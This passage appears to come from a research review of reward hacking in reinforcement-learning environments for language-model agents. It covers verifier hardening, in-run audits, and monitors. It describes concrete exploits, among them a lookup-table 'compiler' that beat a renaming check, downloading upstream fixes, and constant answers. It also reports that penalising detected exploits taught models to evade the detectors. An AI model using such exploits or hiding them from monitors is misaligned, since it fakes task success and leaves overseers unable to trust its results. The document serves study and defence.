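The obvious way to repair a hackable task is to add a test that the exploit fails. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write such tests and first ran each one on the reference solution. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, the reference solution failed 65 (61.9%). Adding any of those 65 to the verifier would have made it reject a correct solution. Six of them were examined more closely, and each contained an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong import or an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation.

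A model judge then decided whether each test that had not failed on the reference would block its exploit. In the runs with this filter, Rajan could check 42 of the judge's positive verdicts by running the test on the reference and the exploit. The judge was wrong in 16 cases, and in each the test accepted both programs. In a run without the filter, the judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

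A new test must therefore pass on the reference and fail on the exploit, and the designer has to run it on both:

| Result on the reference | Result on the exploit | What to do with the test |
|---|---|---|
| pass | fail | keep it |
| pass | pass | discard it, because it blocks nothing |
| fail | either | discard it, because it rejects correct work |

The results depend on the software that runs the tests. In Rajan's filtered runs, a file of exploits had changed since the audit, so 19 of the 20 exploits that the new tests targeted were not the ones the audit had confirmed. A checking script also applied only part of a patch when the rest did not fit, then ran the tests anyway. Neither problem produced an error message. A pipeline should stop when a patch does not apply completely, and should treat a test that crashes or does not run as a failed check.

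In a larger search of the SWE-smith data, Rajan confirmed 324 wrong fixes and, for 290 of them, obtained a test that met both conditions. None of the tests the models wrote for the other 34 met both.

A test that meets both conditions can still fail correct solutions. In the meeting-room task, suppose an exploit books every free room. A new test might require the same tool calls as the reference solution, which makes one search and one booking. The reference passes and the exploit fails, so the test meets both conditions. But an agent that searches twice before booking the right room would also fail. A test that allows only one new booking would block the exploit without failing that agent.

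### Attacking and repairing in a loop

A verifier can have several weaknesses, so blocking one exploit may not be enough. In a task to set up a virtual display, for example, different attacks faked the installed software, the running process and the program that reports the result, so a repair that blocked one would not stop the others.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, found this task in an audit of 1,968 command-line tasks for agents. Three models tried to pass each task without solving it and without seeing the verifier's code. They succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. Of these, 238 came from SETA, a collection of machine-generated tasks.

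A model judge decided which passing attempts were exploits. The researchers checked 49 of the tasks by hand and found no false alarms, but unlike Rajan, they did not run each attempt and a reference solution to compare the results. A later paper by an overlapping team appears to describe the same audit. It also reports 3,632 successful exploits, but counts 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860, so the 16% is best treated as approximate.

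Zhong and colleagues repair verifiers using a loop with three roles. A "hacker" model looks for an exploit, a "fixer" changes the verifier to block it, and a "solver" attempts the task honestly. If the solver fails, the loop discards the change. If it succeeds, the hacker attacks the new version. The loop ends when the hacker finds no more exploits or the budget runs out. The hacker can read the verifier's code, which helps a weaker model find faults that a stronger model might discover without the code.

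On 77 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench, a loop run by Gemini 3 Flash cut the success rate of attacks by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro from 39% to 17%. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, the fixer added a check on the gradients of a statistical model. The check blocked a faked result but also rejected honest solutions that changed the model's objective in a reasonable way.

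The problem was much worse on KernelBench, where the task is to write fast programs for graphics processors. To save computation, the loop there replaced the honest solver with the reference solution. The fixer blocked a standard way of loading custom code that the instructions recommend but the reference solution does not use. The final verifier stopped every test attack but also rejected every honest attempt. After the researchers had the fixer relax the excessive restrictions, at least 92% of honest attempts passed again and the attacks still failed.

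### Separating the verifier from the agent

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) made two main changes to the loop. First, they moved the verifier into a separate environment and copied in only the files the task asks the agent to produce. This prevents the agent from tampering directly with the tests or the software they run on, although the copied files can still carry an attack.

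Second, they made the checks on each repair stricter. A model reviews whether the repair changes what the task requires. The repaired verifier must also accept a stored set of correct solutions, and a new solver must complete the task without hints. The new solver is needed because the stored solutions miss some correct approaches. In one task, the repaired verifier accepted all 11 stored solutions, but the repair had left out a file that a new correct solution needed.

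GPT-5.6 Luna ran the loop, and Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, then tested the results on 102 Terminal Bench tasks and 155 machine-generated SETA tasks. The table shows the share of successful attempts.

| Tasks | Type of attempt | Original | Separate verifier | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench | attack without the verifier's code | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Terminal Bench | attack with the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
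| Terminal Bench | honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| SETA | attack without the verifier's code | 90.1% | 62.8% | 35.1% |
| SETA | attack with the verifier's code | 98.9% | 95.1% | 74.2% |
| SETA | honest attempt | 95.3% | 96.3% | 90.3% |

Separation alone stopped more than half of the otherwise successful attacks on Terminal Bench when the attacker could not read the verifier's code. It made little difference when the attacker could read the code, and most attacks of that kind still succeeded after the loop. A policy in training does not normally see this code, but it can learn something about the checks from thousands of passes and failures.

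The rates are per attempt, but a policy attempts each task many times. After the loop, at least one of three attacks without the code still succeeded on 17.6% of the Terminal Bench tasks and on 50.3% of the SETA tasks. The experiment covered only tasks that the weaker model could solve, so it does not show whether the method works on harder ones.

Zeng and colleagues also ran the loop without any checks on the repairs. On Terminal Bench, this version let through fewer attacks made without the code (7.5%) than the full method did, but it also passed fewer honest attempts, 71.2% compared with 91.2%.

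Some tasks cannot be repaired by changing their tests. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the task's software container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so a verifier there cannot tell whether the agent followed the instruction. The designer has to change the environment or drop the task.

### Verifiers that reject correct work

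Verifiers can reject correct work even if nobody has tightened them. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of the benchmark's problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject working solutions, although OpenAI had created the benchmark to remove impossible tasks from an earlier one. This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because such tests are more likely to turn up in problems that models often fail.

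Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, looked for the same fault in SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks from real software projects. Two models examined every condition the tests impose on a fix. When either model suspected that a condition was unfair, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference on that point. The fault counted only if the agents ran the alternative fix and it failed the tests. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had at least one test with this fault.

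In one task, the issue called for a warning about an outdated feature but did not specify the warning's wording. The test required the original developers' exact sentence. Some attempts happened to match it and passed, while others resolved the issue but failed only because of their wording. Training then rewards the policy for guessing the sentence.

This fault also makes many tasks look too hard. In a sample of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, 74% of the tasks that the untrained model never solved had tests that reject correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Dropping all unsolved tasks removes the faulty ones among them but keeps the faulty tasks with mixed results, which accounted for 19.5% of the groups of attempts that gave the policy a training signal.

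Zhang and colleagues usually repaired a task by adding the missing requirement to the instruction, without changing the tests. In one case, a single added sentence raised the untrained model's successes from zero to seven out of eight. The added text was not allowed to reveal the solution, and the repaired task had to pass the audit again. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs met these conditions, and the researchers removed the remaining faulty tasks.

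### Why model-written verifiers are often too strict

Language models tend to make this error when they write verifiers. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write a verifier for each of 222 tasks, given the task's instruction and environment, and ran the verifiers on hidden sets of correct and incorrect solutions. Depending on the model, the verifiers accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of the correct solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of the incorrect ones. GPT-6 Astra's verifiers had the best overall result, accepting 67.4% of the correct solutions and rejecting 94.6% of the incorrect ones.

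Most of the wrongly rejected solutions came from verifiers that rejected every solution to a task. Such a verifier would get a perfect score in an audit that tried only exploits. In one example, the verifier's list of permitted tools omitted a harmless query, so it failed every solution that used the query. The model had tested the verifier on a solution of its own, but that solution did not use the query and failed for another reason. The model then submitted the verifier without ever seeing it accept a correct solution.

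*SWEPatchTest* (2026) found a similar imbalance in tests that models wrote for software repairs. The setup that best detected wrong patches, scoring 88.57%, accepted only 50.20% of correct ones.

Verifiers can avoid unfair checks by testing only what the instruction specifies. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, the verifiers test the program only through the interface named in the instruction, such as its command line or file format. They inspect the source code only to enforce rules that the instruction states, so a correct program can otherwise have any internal structure.

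Researchers can easily mistake a faulty verifier for a weak model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 faults in the verifiers of one set of software tasks. Of these, 24 made a verifier reject correct work and two made one accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

### Weighing the two errors

Accepting wrong work and rejecting correct work both change what the policy learns from its rewards. Let q be the share of attempts that are correct, A the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts, and W the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. The share of rewarded attempts that are wrong is then

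(1 − q)·W / (q·A + (1 − q)·W)

Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts at hard tasks and only 50 are correct. The table compares an original verifier with two repaired versions.

| Verifier | A | W | Correct attempts rewarded | Wrong attempts rewarded | Wrong share of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 4% | 50 | 38 | 43% |
| Repaired, but too strict | 50% | 2% | 25 | 19 | 43% |
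| Repaired without side effects | 100% | 2% | 50 | 19 | 28% |

Both repairs halve the number of wrong attempts that earn a reward, but the strict version also halves the number of correct ones, so it makes rewards rarer without making them more reliable. A repair makes rewards more reliable only if it reduces rewarded wrong attempts by a larger proportion than rewarded correct ones. The Terminal Bench repairs by Zhong and colleagues probably did this, since successful attacks fell by more than half and honest passes by about a seventh.

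The example also shows why even a low rate of wrong acceptance can be a problem on hard tasks, where few attempts are correct. The original verifier accepts only one wrong attempt in 25, but 43% of the attempts it rewards are wrong. If half of all attempts were correct, that share would be about 4%.

The calculation treats errors as random, but real verifiers tend to repeat the same mistakes, and a policy can learn to exploit them. In controlled experiments, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that different patterns of error could slow learning, stop it early or make it collapse, and that the overall error rate did not reliably predict which would happen. An audit should therefore record the kinds of wrong work a verifier accepts and the kinds of correct work it rejects.

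Training results so far support removing unfair tests more clearly than they support blocking exploits. Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 original SWE-Gym tasks and separately on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty, with three seeds each. The models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two held-out benchmarks. Dropping the unsolved tasks from the original set gave no average gain.

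The same researchers found that 26.1% of the distinct passing patches on the audited tasks were wrong. They added tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong patches, but this made no detectable difference to the held-out scores. Rajan cites a similar result from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), where leaky tests changed the held-out score on short programming problems by only 0.20 points. In the SWE-Gym experiment, however, the held-out benchmarks used their original tests, which also accept some wrong patches, so a policy that had learned to write fewer wrong patches would not necessarily have scored higher.

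## Catching exploits during training

Even a careful audit misses some exploits that the policy can find, because training is a much larger search for flaws. Researchers who study the training records during the run can repair an environment before the policy learns much from a flaw.

### Why training finds flaws that audits miss

A policy makes far more attempts during training than an audit does. If an exploit turns up in one of every 1,000 attempts, it has a 0.3% chance of appearing in an audit of three attempts and a 98% chance of appearing in 4,000 training attempts. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 147 environments in 200 steps of at least 3,200 attempts each, an average of more than 4,000 attempts per environment.

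Training also makes a successful exploit more frequent, whereas the attacking model in an audit usually stays the same. If one of 16 attempts at a task passes by using an exploit and the other 15 fail, GRPO gives the exploit an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26, which makes the policy more likely to use the exploit again.

However, training does not amplify every exploit. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model to multiply single digits, with a verifier that accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer for each of 64 problems. Before training, 12.8% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, but the share ended at 16.0% when all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer. That rise is within the margin of error, but with a larger learning rate the increase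 was clear.

The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training discourages a wrong answer that earns a reward on one problem and nothing on the other 63 far more often than it encourages it. An exploit that works across a whole environment, such as reading a solution left in the same folder for every task, is more likely to spread than one that relies on a mistake in a single task's tests.

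### Auditing 147 environments during a run

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no one can identify exploits from the training record alone. The full record of tasks, answers and verdicts would look the same whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were wrong, so finding the wrong ones requires some outside knowledge of what counts as correct.

Zarov and colleagues, at the company General Reasoning, got this knowledge by examining what the policy had actually done. Their model has 120 billion parameters and usually works as a team, in which one agent can hire up to eight others. They checked the environments before training, then audited the run every one to three days. Each round covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions, where a session is one attempt at a task, and used four kinds of check:

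- **Rules that every session should obey.** A session should have only one final result, should accept no results after that, and should never produce an infinite or undefined reward.
- **Failure rates.** The audit counted sessions that ended because of a fault in the environment or the computing system.
- **Suspicious tool use.** Scripts searched for signs such as reading the grader's files, looking up later versions of a program, downloading from code-hosting sites or looping through the environment's test files.
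- **Unusual scores.** A large cluster of sessions with exactly the same score often meant that a constant answer was earning it. For the three best sessions in each environment, the auditors also rebuilt the submitted work from the record of edits and checked what it did.

The auditors confirmed each finding in the raw logs before changing anything. Over the run they made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories, the code folders that define the environments. The table shows how many environments needed a fix for each type of reward flaw, and some had several types.

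| Flaw | What the policy could do | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked references | read answers, marking guides or hidden test names in feedback and error messages | 60 |
| Constant answers | earn much of the score with one fixed response | 16 |
| Delegation | call an existing program instead of building one | 15 |
| Recoverable solutions | find the solution in files, version history or online | 14 |
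| Poor reward design | earn reward by making more tool calls or playing passively | 11 |
| Lookup tables | store the right outputs for known test inputs | 2 |

These figures count flaws whether or not the policy learned to exploit them. An environment that leaked its reference answers appears in the table even if no session used them. Another 34 environments graded work wrongly or contained broken tasks.

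The figures also don't give a failure rate for machine-generated environments, because Zarov and colleagues do not say which of the 147 environments a language model wrote. General Reasoning built most of them itself. Among the outside sources they name, SWE-smith is known to contain generated tasks, unlike SWE-Gym. Both leaked solutions through version control. In SWE-smith, the bug was an uncommitted change, so a single command restored the correct code. In SWE-Gym, the policy could look up the developers' fix in the project's later history.

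The agents had administrator rights in their workspace and could rewrite almost any file there, including the tools that a check might use. Zarov and colleagues therefore also separated the verifier from the agent. They kept the reference answers on another server and brought in hidden tests only for grading.

### How exploits moved from one route to another

Blocking an exploit does not remove the incentive behind it. After Zarov and colleagues removed the projects' later history from OpenSWE, another set of software tasks, 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. In SWE-rebench V2, a similar set, 11 of the 19 perfect scores came from sessions with such downloads.

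Zarov and colleagues describe this as the behaviour moving to a new route. They do not report how many sessions used downloads before the fix, and some may already have. The difference in reward still shows why downloads would become more common.

Some tasks needed to install software from the internet, so instead of blocking all access, the team wrote rules for each environment that allowed particular sites and addresses. Even a permitted site could reveal the solution. A public server for Go packages also supplied later versions of the program under repair, including copies under other owners' names, so the rules had to block those separately.

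The lookup table came from a task to build a C compiler. The test programs were visible in the workspace, and so was gcc, an existing compiler the environment needed for other steps. To catch stored answers, the environment also graded each submission on copies of the test programs with different variable names and spacing.

One agent ran gcc on the visible programs and stored the outputs in a table. Its own "compiler" removed spacing and comments from each program, replaced all names with a placeholder, and looked up the resulting text in the table. The altered copies produced the same text as the originals, so the table worked for all 518 of them. This compiler scored 1,247, while the best honest one scored 289.

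Zarov and colleagues then changed the test programs in other ways, for example by writing numbers differently or adding unnecessary brackets. The table now failed on 98.6% of the programs. A more elaborate table might undo these changes too, and the researchers think the only complete fix is to use new programs for every build.

Delegation needed the same approach. In one task, the agent had to write a database server in Rust, but its Rust program only started a server written in Python. A restricted mode should have prevented this, but it had failed to start, and the grader had continued without it. The team removed Python and also began checking the source code and the finished program for any way to start another program, including ways that no agent had yet used.

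### Scoring trivial policies near zero

Submissions could earn some of the highest rewards without using hidden answers. In one environment, the task was to write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for a format called WebAssembly. A submission that printed "error" every time scored 28.74, or 75% of the best honest score. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended at exactly that score, the kind of cluster the audit looked for.

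In another environment, the task was to write a graphics driver, and 93% of the visible tests for one component expected it to report a failure. The three best drivers scored between 0.71 and 0.76, and each got about 80% of its score from a version of that component that always reported a failure. The best honest driver scored 0.37.

The scoring rule can remove this advantage. Suppose a program should reject 93 of 100 test inputs as invalid and accept the other seven. The table compares three ways to score four programs. The "partly working" program accepts 60% of the valid inputs and rejects 80% of the invalid ones.

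| Program | Share correct | Product of the two rates | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Partly working | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The product rule multiplies the share of valid inputs the program accepts by the share of invalid inputs it rejects. Youden's J adds these two shares and subtracts 1. Zarov and colleagues found the product rule in an environment for testing cryptographic software. The rule gave no credit for a constant answer but a quarter of full credit for a coin flip. In a simulation, guessing scored about 12,200, eight times as much as a partial version of the real software.

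These numbers matter because training compares attempts with each other. If most attempts in a group reject everything and one partly works, scoring by the share correct gives that one the lowest reward, and training discourages it. Youden's J gives it the highest reward. Scoring trivial policies low therefore removes the exploit and also rewards early progress on the real skill.

Guessing by coin flip scores zero on average, but with seven valid inputs some guessers will score well by luck. The test set therefore also needs enough cases of each kind.

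The team now keeps permanent tests confirming that a program scores close to zero if it always passes, always fails, returns nothing or gives a constant answer.

### When an exploit looks like progress

The Avalon-M1 run also had an outer loop, a curriculum that chose how often to use each environment. It favoured environments where the reward was changing. For each one, it kept a running average g of the changes in reward:

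new g = 0.993 · old g + 0.007 · latest change

The change is measured in standard deviations of that environment's reward and limited to between −6 and 6. The probability of choosing an environment is proportional to

exp(|g| / 0.1)

so an environment whose |g| is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times as many attempts. The aim is to spend less time on environments where the policy has stopped improving.

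A newly discovered exploit also raises the reward, so this curriculum would probably send the policy back to the flawed environment more often. This is inferred from the formula, and Zarov and colleagues do not test it. The largest possible single jump in reward would raise g from 0 to 0.042 and the environment's weight by about 52%. If the reward then stayed constant, g would take about 100 steps to fall by half, in a run of 200 steps.

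The effect is moderate for one jump but larger if the exploit spreads over several steps. Ten changes of one standard deviation each would roughly double the weight. The extra attempts would give the policy more practice at the exploit. Once the exploit worked every time, the reward would stop rising and the environment would gradually lose its extra share.

Repairs also affect the curriculum. If the auditors removed the exploit soon after it appeared, the fall in reward would cancel much of the earlier rise in g. If they removed it much later, the fall in reward could make g negative. Because the formula ignores the sign of g, the environment would then get extra attempts again, but with a better reward function.

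Within an environment, a separate rule prioritized tasks on which attempts in the same group earned different rewards. This rule has the same weakness as solve-rate selection, because an exploit that works on only some attempts also produces different rewards.

Real learning raises the reward just as exploits do, so a curriculum can't ignore these increases. But the curriculum already calculates where the reward is changing fastest, and auditors could use this information to decide which sessions to read first.

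### Judging the code before it runs

The Avalon-M1 auditors looked for exploits after the policy had received its reward. A detector can also act before the reward is given. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a model trained to build machine-learning systems on 5,758 tasks, many of them from an automated pipeline. A typical task provides training data and a sample file showing the output format, and the model must produce a file of predictions.

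In early experiments with smaller models, the reward on difficult tasks quickly levelled off at a very low value. The developers found that the models were exploiting the scorer. One model, for example, submitted the sample file with its rows shuffled. The developers then had o3-mini, a language model from OpenAI, read each program before it ran. Code it flagged as an exploit did not run and got a reward of −0.5, while ordinary scores ranged from 0 to 1.

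This saves computing time and stops known tricks immediately. But the developers report no error rate for the judge and no comparison with a run without it. A judge that reads only the code may also misjudge what the code will do on the actual data. For the shuffled file, a scoring rule that gives no credit for random or constant predictions would be simpler and would not depend on recognising the trick.

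### Checking the same answer with a stricter verifier

Another method compares two verifiers. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) uses puzzles in which the policy sees several trains with their cars and has to write a logical rule that explains which ones travel east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The ordinary verifier checks only whether the rule classifies the given trains correctly, so a policy can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any pattern.

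The stricter verifier tests the same answer on the same puzzle with the trains and cars renamed, so a real rule still works but a list of names fails. An answer that passes only the ordinary verifier counts as a shortcut.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with each verifier. With the ordinary verifier, the rewards from the two checks stayed close until about step 250 and then diverged, reaching a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. With the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

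The gap shows only shortcuts that fail after renaming. A policy could describe each eastbound train by listing the colours and shapes of all its cars. Renaming does not change these, so both verifiers might accept the long list. The compiler table in the Avalon-M1 run defeated a renaming check in a similar way.

Existing models showed a similar pattern. Olmo-3 32B took no shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles, while Olmo-3.1, which had more reinforcement learning, took 13. The smallest GPT-5 model took 368. Across all models, 458 shortcuts occurred in the upper half of the difficulty levels and 40 in the lower half. An outer loop that keeps looking for harder tasks may therefore make exploits more common.

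EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* applies the two-verifier method to code. Its test collection, djinn, contains about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own faulty verifier, which is compared with a secure one. The faults range from accepting any program that contains a certain comment to letting the submitted program change the inputs the verifier uses to calculate the right answers.

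EleutherAI, a research group, expected reinforcement learning to teach Qwen 3 models to use these exploits, but the models learned to do so very slowly unless instructed to look for them. In one run, the gap between the verifiers grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Part of that gap came from honest attempts with bugs that the faulty verifier's tests missed.

Some types of model seem more likely to use exploits than others. After training on examples of 13 exploit types, the larger Qwen 3 model and the smaller GPT-OSS model each found about 35% of the exploits in 13 new types when asked to look for them. When not asked, the GPT-OSS model still used about 25% and the Qwen model less than 5%. A training run in which one model uses no exploits is therefore weak evidence that the environment is safe for another model.

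### Planting exploits on purpose

Exploits are easiest to detect when the designer knows exactly where they are. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added a simulated file system to 21 text games. In some games, a file contained the solution or the game's code had a deliberate bug. In two-player games, the agent could find the opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent read. Software recorded every use of these exploits, so nobody had to judge the agent's behaviour.

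Twelve models each played series of three games. On average, they used a planted exploit in 17.2% of the series, with individual models between 8.5% and 28.5%. The rate depended strongly on the type of exploit, at 34.8% for bugs and 3.8% for inserting text. In separate experiments, models generally used exploits more often in harder games. Explicitly forbidding exploits reduced their use but did not eliminate it. In long series of word games, a model that had used an exploit once almost always used it again.

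A planted exploit gives a clear signal, but only about that kind of exploit. Roth and colleagues also note that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and that the method needs a game without other bugs. They leave its use during training to future work. Adding exploits to the training tasks could teach the policy to use them, since a win still earns the full reward. Testing the policy on such tasks at regular intervals, without training on the results, would be safer. EleutherAI plans to study how well such tests work.

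### Does penalising exploits teach concealment?

A policy penalized for a detected exploit can earn more reward by dropping the exploit or by using it in a form the detector misses. If it learns to evade the detector, detections fall while the problem remains, and auditors lose a warning sign they could have used to repair the environment.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, penalised a small language model for exploits that either a judge model or a probe detected, running each version of the experiment ten times. In a coding environment, the model still learned the exploit in most runs, and its answers changed in ways that made the detectors less accurate. Stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed more exploits but also more often taught the model to evade detection.

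A detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted its success. Simulated detectors that were 70% or 90% accurate did as well as or better than real ones that were at least as accurate. The simulated detectors' mistakes were random, so the policy had no pattern to learn. With better-designed detectors and penalties, however, Wong and colleagues reduced exploits in two other environments, in some cases to the level before training, so concealment is not inevitable.

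*Countdown-Code* (2026) also supports penalties. A 7-billion-parameter model had learned exploits from earlier training examples. With a fixed penalty for each detected exploit, its true performance recovered and continued to improve. Removing the exploits from those earlier examples also worked, and exploits stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning.

The penalty in *Countdown-Code* relied on some access to the true reward or to whether an attempt was an exploit. This may explain much of the difference, because a policy cannot easily evade a detector with access to the right answer. The studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation is uncertain. A designer who has only a judge model or a probe should expect a result closer to that of the coding experiment by Wong and colleagues.

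Repairing the environment avoids part of the risk, because the policy has no reason to hide an exploit that earns no reward. But a repair often adds a new check, which the policy may also learn to pass. Zarov and colleagues recommend that warnings raised while a program runs inform the auditors without blocking the work. They reason that such warnings can be wrong, and that 23 environments needed fixes for blocked honest work or hidden results. The policy also has no incentive to avoid a warning that does not affect the reward.

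Where a repair is not possible, people or a trusted test can check a sample of the accepted answers. Moya and colleagues used such checks to adjust training directly. In their experiments, the model produced fewer wrong answers that the verifier accepted and more correct answers, even though they checked only some of the answers. The method still depends on correct labels, and the adjustment must be strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward for wrong answers.

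## Testing whether training built the intended skill

Training reward can rise without the intended skill even when nobody has found an exploit, so designers also need evidence from outside the training environments. Suppose a policy trains on generated debugging tasks and its average reward rises from 0.3 to 0.8. Four further measurements help to explain the rise:

- a held-out test of the same skill, with new debugging tasks and carefully checked verifiers
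- a transfer test in environments that other people built
- a comparison with a copy of the model that gets the same amount of training on other tasks
- an inspection of how the policy reached its successes.

The transfer test is useful because tasks from one generator tend to share wording, tools and mistakes, and a policy can learn these along with the skill. The comparison is necessary because reinforcement learning can raise a score regardless of what the tasks teach. For instance, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites an experiment in which random rewards produced large gains on a mathematics benchmark because of a bias in GRPO. Inspection can reveal problems that scores don't show, such as the wrong fixes in SWE-smith's training data or the high-scoring humanoids that BIRD's viewers judged unnatural.

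### Reading the results

Each kind of faulty environment tends to leave its own pattern:

| Environment | Training reward | Held-out score | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | rises | rises more than with other training | show the intended skill |
| Exploitable | rises | stays flat or falls | contain wrong work that the verifier accepts |
| Trivial | starts high and stays high | stays flat | are correct from the start |
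| Detached | rises | rises no more than with other training | are correct but rely on something else |

An exploitable environment and a detached one can both produce a rising reward and a flat held-out score, so it is often impossible to tell them apart from scores alone. Grading the same attempts with a stricter verifier, as Helff and colleagues did, can help.

A held-out score may stay flat because the test is too small to detect improvement, or so hard that the policy fails it with or without the skill. If the score rises on new tasks from the same generator but not in other people's environments, the policy may have learned a narrow version of the skill, the generator's conventions, or an exploit that works on all of the generator's verifiers. The verifier may be unsound even if the held-out score rises, because a policy that learns to repair easy faults properly and exploit the verifier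 on hard ones would raise both the training and held-out scores.

### Three tests of transfer

Training on generated environments has improved scores on outside benchmarks, as it did for web tasks with the verified websites. Results from three other systems, ReSyn, CodeGym and TRACE, suggest how far such gains extend.

In *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote training environments based on about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring". Each environment is a Python program that generates reasoning puzzles at five levels of difficulty and checks the answers. A model judge reviewed the environments, and the pipeline dropped any whose puzzles did not become harder at higher levels. The remaining 418 environments supplied 16,000 puzzles for training a 7-billion-parameter model.

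Du, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, turned programming problems into tool-use exercises. In one, the agent must find the number closest to a target in a sorted list, but can only look up one position at a time. To check that each exercise was solvable, they had a language model write ten programs that call the tools, and required at least one to pass every test. They then kept only exercises that needed at least ten tool calls and that a 32-billion-parameter model solved in at most one of four attempts. This left about 13,000 environments.

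Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built environments around an agent's weaknesses. The agent first attempts tasks in a target environment. A language model lists the capabilities that the tasks require, such as checking whether a booking qualifies for cancellation before cancelling it, and marks in which attempts each capability is missing. TRACE keeps a capability if

(share of failures that lack it) − (share of successes that lack it) ≥ 0.20

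where both shares count only attempts that needed the capability. Its absence must also affect at least 10% of all failures. The subtraction removes supposed weaknesses that are just as common in successful attempts. A language model then writes one environment for each remaining capability. Each environment trains its own adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and a router learns which adapter to use for each token.

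The table shows the main results and how closely each test resembles the training tasks.

| System | Test | Resemblance to the training tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReSyn | BBH, varied reasoning problems | some training topics came from this test | 65.9% → 75.2% |
| ReSyn | BBEH, harder versions of the BBH tasks | indirect overlap in topics | 11.2% → 14.3% |
| ReSyn | GSM8K, school mathematics | little overlap | 82.3% → 91.4% |
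| ReSyn | AIME 2024, competition mathematics | probably little overlap | 9.8% → 14.0% |
| CodeGym | τ-Bench, customer service | different subject, also uses tools | up 8.7 points |
| TRACE | τ²-bench, customer service | same tools, and its failures guided the training | 32.9% → 48.2% |
| TRACE | SWE-bench Verified, software repair | same kind of task from a separate source | 26.0% → 41.0% |

CodeGym's result, measured on a 32-billion-parameter model, is good evidence of transfer because programming puzzles have little in common with customer service beyond the use of tools. Du and colleagues also noticed that models that reason at length sometimes stopped calling tools once they had enough information and worked out the rest themselves. These models answered correctly but, as in a detached environment, practised calculation instead of tool use. The researchers therefore made the inputs harder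 to handle without tools.

TRACE's result on τ²-bench is less independent, since the model's failures on that benchmark determined which environments the system built. Kang and colleagues also tested the model trained for τ²-bench on ToolSandbox, another tool benchmark, without further training. Its average score rose from 0.411 to 0.482, but the number of perfect results rose only from 19 to 20 out of 129. When trained for ToolSandbox itself, the model averaged 0.552 and had 26 perfect results.

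### How much of the gain comes from the environments?

Kang and colleagues gave the competing methods on τ²-bench the same training budget. Training in Agent World Model's environments brought the same base model to 38.4%, and training directly on the benchmark brought it to 37.8%. An optimised prompt describing the diagnosed weaknesses brought the model to 39.6% without any training.

TRACE's 48.2% is well above all of these, but much of the lead depends on the router. A single adapter trained on all of TRACE's environments reached 40.9%, which is four more tasks out of 164 than with Agent World Model, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the whole system than for the environments alone. TRACE helped a stronger 27-billion-parameter model less, raising its scores from 50.0% to 59.1% on τ²-bench and from 68.0% to 73.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

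ReSyn's gain on BBH may partly reflect a better approach to unfamiliar questions. Adding three worked examples to the prompt cut the trained model's lead over the untrained one from 9.3 points to 2.8 (73.2% against 70.4%). ReSyn suggests that imitating the examples may hold the trained model back. On BBEH, the trained model scored 14.3%, close to the 13.1% earned by always giving the most common answer to each type of task.

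The mathematics gains are more independent of the training topics, although the rise on AIME is only about one more problem out of 30. The baseline is also the untrained version of the model, so the gains don't show how much other training would have helped.

He and colleagues did compare different ways of checking answers:

| Source of the reward | BBH | BBEH |
|---|---|---|
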